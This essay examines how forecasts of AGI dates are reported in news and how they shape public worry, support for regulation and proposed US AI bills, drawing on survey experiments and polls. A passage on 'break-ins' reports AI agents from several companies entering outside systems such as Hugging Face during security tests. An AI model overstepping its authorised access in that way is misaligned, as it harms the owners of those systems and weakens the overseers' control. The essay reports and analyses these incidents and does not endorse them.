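General news outlets now print dates that readers once had to look for on specialist forums. In September 2026, a local television station in Tallahassee, Florida, carried a national Scripps story, *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026). Its summary said AI could exterminate humanity "within the decade". Eight days earlier, the conservative site Townhall had published *AI Insider Says 'Superintelligence' Could Wipe Out Humanity by 2030* (Charles, 2026). In November, Croxton's headline for readers in government and defence said superintelligence might arrive "as soon as next year".

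These headlines present a forecast as news because of who made it. Charles's headline cites an "AI insider", and Brown's summary cites people in the AI industry. Journalists have usually chosen sources on AGI this way. The word "could" leaves out most of what a reader needs, since the Townhall headline would fit a forecaster who gives extinction by 2030 a 1% chance as well as one who gives it a 60% chance.

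A few headlines aren't enough to show how much coverage of AGI dates has grown. Researchers would have to track the same outlets for several years and compare the number of stories about AGI dates with the total number about AI. If an outlet published 2 stories about AGI dates among 100 about AI in 2022, and 20 among 1,000 in 2026, the number would have grown tenfold, but their share of its AI coverage would still be 2%.

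### Experiments with dates

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether forecasting an earlier date makes people more worried. In March 2024 they randomly divided 2,440 US adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth group read no forecast. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, said how worried they were, and gave their opinion of policies such as retraining and a universal basic income.

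In UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), Menon and Zhang found that forecasts with earlier dates generally did not increase worry about losing jobs or support for any of the policies in the study. Taken together, the three groups that had read a forecast were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but no more supportive of the policies.

UC Merced's press release *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. It also says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to reconcile with that result. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more believable than 2026. If so, an early date can weaken a warning by making it less credible. But their experiment didn't measure whether people believed the forecasts. The 2060 group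 also differed significantly from the control group while the other two did not, which is only weak evidence that the three dates had different effects.

Menon and Zhang's experiment could easily have missed a small effect, though it provides stronger evidence against a large one. With about 610 people in each group, it would usually have detected a difference of 0.16 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th to the 56th percentile of worry. The experiment is also worth repeating because Americans have since read about AI that broke into other companies' systems and proved famous theorems, so an early date may no longer sound so unlikely.

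In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested warnings about different subjects on 1,063 people. Warnings about jobs and children mobilised them most, and warnings about human extinction least. They argue that people avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to picture and can't connect extinction to their own lives. The researchers want to mobilise the public, so they compared how well the warnings work, and their results don't show whether the warnings are true.

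People may not need to believe any forecast to support regulation. In Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), respondents supported six policies, including government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Support for some rules is also so high that a forecast could hardly raise it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of Americans wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

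### Does talk of AGI distract from present harms?

Many critics think AGI forecasts draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a Nature editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". This criticism depends on the assumption that attention is limited, so that more worry about extinction leaves less attention for everything else.

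Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and preregistered their hypotheses before collecting the data. Each participant read five news items about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group that read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times, so that the items would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

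The third experiment, in June 2024, reused measures from the first two. The table gives the average change in ratings after people read about existential risk.

| Rating | First measured | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
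| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Reading about existential risk reliably made people think AI was more capable of causing it. It didn't reliably change their views on immediate harms, which they still considered more likely. The only sign of distraction is the 0.42 fall in the impact rating, which narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and disappeared in the larger repeat. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.16 on a ten-point scale, so any distraction of this kind is probably small.

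*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites the result to support the broader view that people who start to worry about one danger from AI usually worry more about the others too. The experiments support this only weakly. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction found immediate harms more plausible, but in the third the effect was smaller and no longer significant.

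Critics can reply that they meant the attention of officials, which these ratings don't measure. A survey participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a parliamentary committee that spends a morning on extinction can't also spend it on facial recognition, and officials have limited staff and money. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that fear of extinction, as wealthy countries present it, encourages investment in the digital economy at the expense of people in poorer countries. The survey covered American and British adults, so it has little bearing on this objection.

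This is a good reply, but the critics still need to support their claim. Someone could count hearings, bills and enforcement cases on present harms, and compare legislatures that took up AGI with similar ones that didn't. American state legislators clearly didn't stop working on other AI issues. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash* reports that they introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, ranging from simple disclosure rules to bans on new data centres. The White House framework of March 2026 mainly sought to override state rules, and the federal measures it supported concerned subjects such as child safety. Legislators might have done still more about present harms if nobody had mentioned AGI, but these numbers make a large distraction harder to believe.

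A UK House of Lords committee said that fears of human extinction were exaggerated and must not divert policymakers from more immediate problems. It still thought catastrophe possible, though unlikely, and noted that there were no early-warning indicators.

### Which officials use forecasts

Politicians seem to find it easier to repeat a warning about AGI than a predicted date for its arrival. António Guterres cited scientists' alarm in 2023 without adopting anyone's timeline. In his victory speech of 3 November 2026, quoted by the government news site Nextgov, Senator Jon Ossoff attacked technology leaders who "dig bunkers for themselves" while warning that their AI might cause human extinction. He used the warning as evidence against the people who gave it. He didn't have to decide whether they were right, because building something you think may kill everyone looks bad even if you are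 wrong.

Predicting a date for AGI is especially risky for politicians. If one tells voters that AGI will arrive by 2028 and it doesn't, an opponent can quote the prediction in 2029. Officials who reject early dates take a similar risk, as some White House advisers did in 2025 when they dismissed the idea that AGI was imminent.

Laws depend on assumptions about time even when legislators don't mention a date. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major proposals in the US Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval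 before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, so if Congress passed it on 1 January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. Lifland and colleagues put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35–65%, in which case the measures could easily come too late. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040, which would probably leave enough time. A new regulator has to hire people and write rules whatever its founders expect, so the delay doesn't prove that the draft's supporters share Erdil's view.

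Approval before release may come too late to address the main worry of the forecasters who expect the earliest dates, which is AI that a company uses internally to speed up its own research. A company could do this for months before asking to release anything. Evaluators inside the company might notice, so the SAFE AI Act, despite its slow start, fits these forecasts better than the MONITOR Act does.

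### Forecasts or break-ins?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had also disclosed that their models had entered outside systems during tests. People in AI policy had long hoped for such an incident. Leicht's *Against Wake-Up Calls* describes groups that answer every objection to an unpopular proposal by saying a shocking event will soon make it popular.

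An incident can draw political attention more easily than a forecast because it has a victim and a company that has to answer questions, and nobody can dismiss it as speculation. Quinnipiac's pollsters opened their September release by mentioning recent warnings about "rogue AI agents", and 73% of their respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A CBS poll that month, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

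But the one direct comparison shows little change. In March, before the break-ins, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In September it was 53%, a difference well within ordinary polling error. People may have become more afraid of what AI could do to the world without changing their minds about their own daily lives. The title of YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) suggests the same. Even after the break-ins, 52% of Quinnipiac's respondents were more worried about people using AI to do harm, while 33% were more worried about AI agents acting on their own.

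The wave of forecasts of earlier AGI came in November, so it can't have caused the September poll results. Older forecasts may still have contributed, because someone who has heard that AI could escape human control will see a break-in as more than a security bug. Other possible causes were present by early October. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, mention company leaders calling for a slowdown and midterm campaigns in which data centres had become an issue. In their Associated Press poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

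By the time Transformer described the three proposals in December, Congress had seen the break-ins, AI's results in mathematics, an election and the new forecasts, so the proposals' timing can't show which of these led to them. An experiment could separate some of these influences by showing one group a report of a break-in, a second group an early forecast, a third group both and a fourth neither. If concern rose more in the third group than in the first two combined, that would suggest that forecasts mainly affect how people interpret incidents. Legislative staff would be more informative participants than the general public, but much harder to recruit.

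Political attention may also divide along party lines. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, started from the observation that AI had not become strongly polarising, although people were widely pessimistic about its effect on jobs. By September, YouGov found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. If that gap widens, some voters may start to judge an AGI forecast by which party repeats it.

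### The case against more forecasts

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think that people already know enough to act and should spend much less time on predicting when AGI will arrive. In their view, the risk of catastrophe has been unacceptably high for years, and a pause would be right whether AGI is two years away or ten. They think a plan that changes with every new AI model was probably a bad one. They have seen people abandon promising projects that would have peaked in 2029 for hurried ones that achieved less. They also think a precise date frightens newcomers and leads everyone else to quibble about the forecast.

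Menon and Zhang's results support part of this, since earlier dates didn't increase public support for new policies. But the campaigners' opponents are mostly thinking of people who will make important decisions, including officials. They reply that many of these people don't yet believe that AGI could come soon, and that careful models have already persuaded some of them to take the possibility seriously. They also say that a specific scenario can help people who vaguely feel that AGI is inevitable and that nothing can be done.

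Neither side has tested its claim on officials. The campaigners are right that another small revision to a median date is useless to someone who wants a pause regardless of the date. It would be more useful to a legislator choosing between a law that starts in 18 months and a weaker one that starts in three months.
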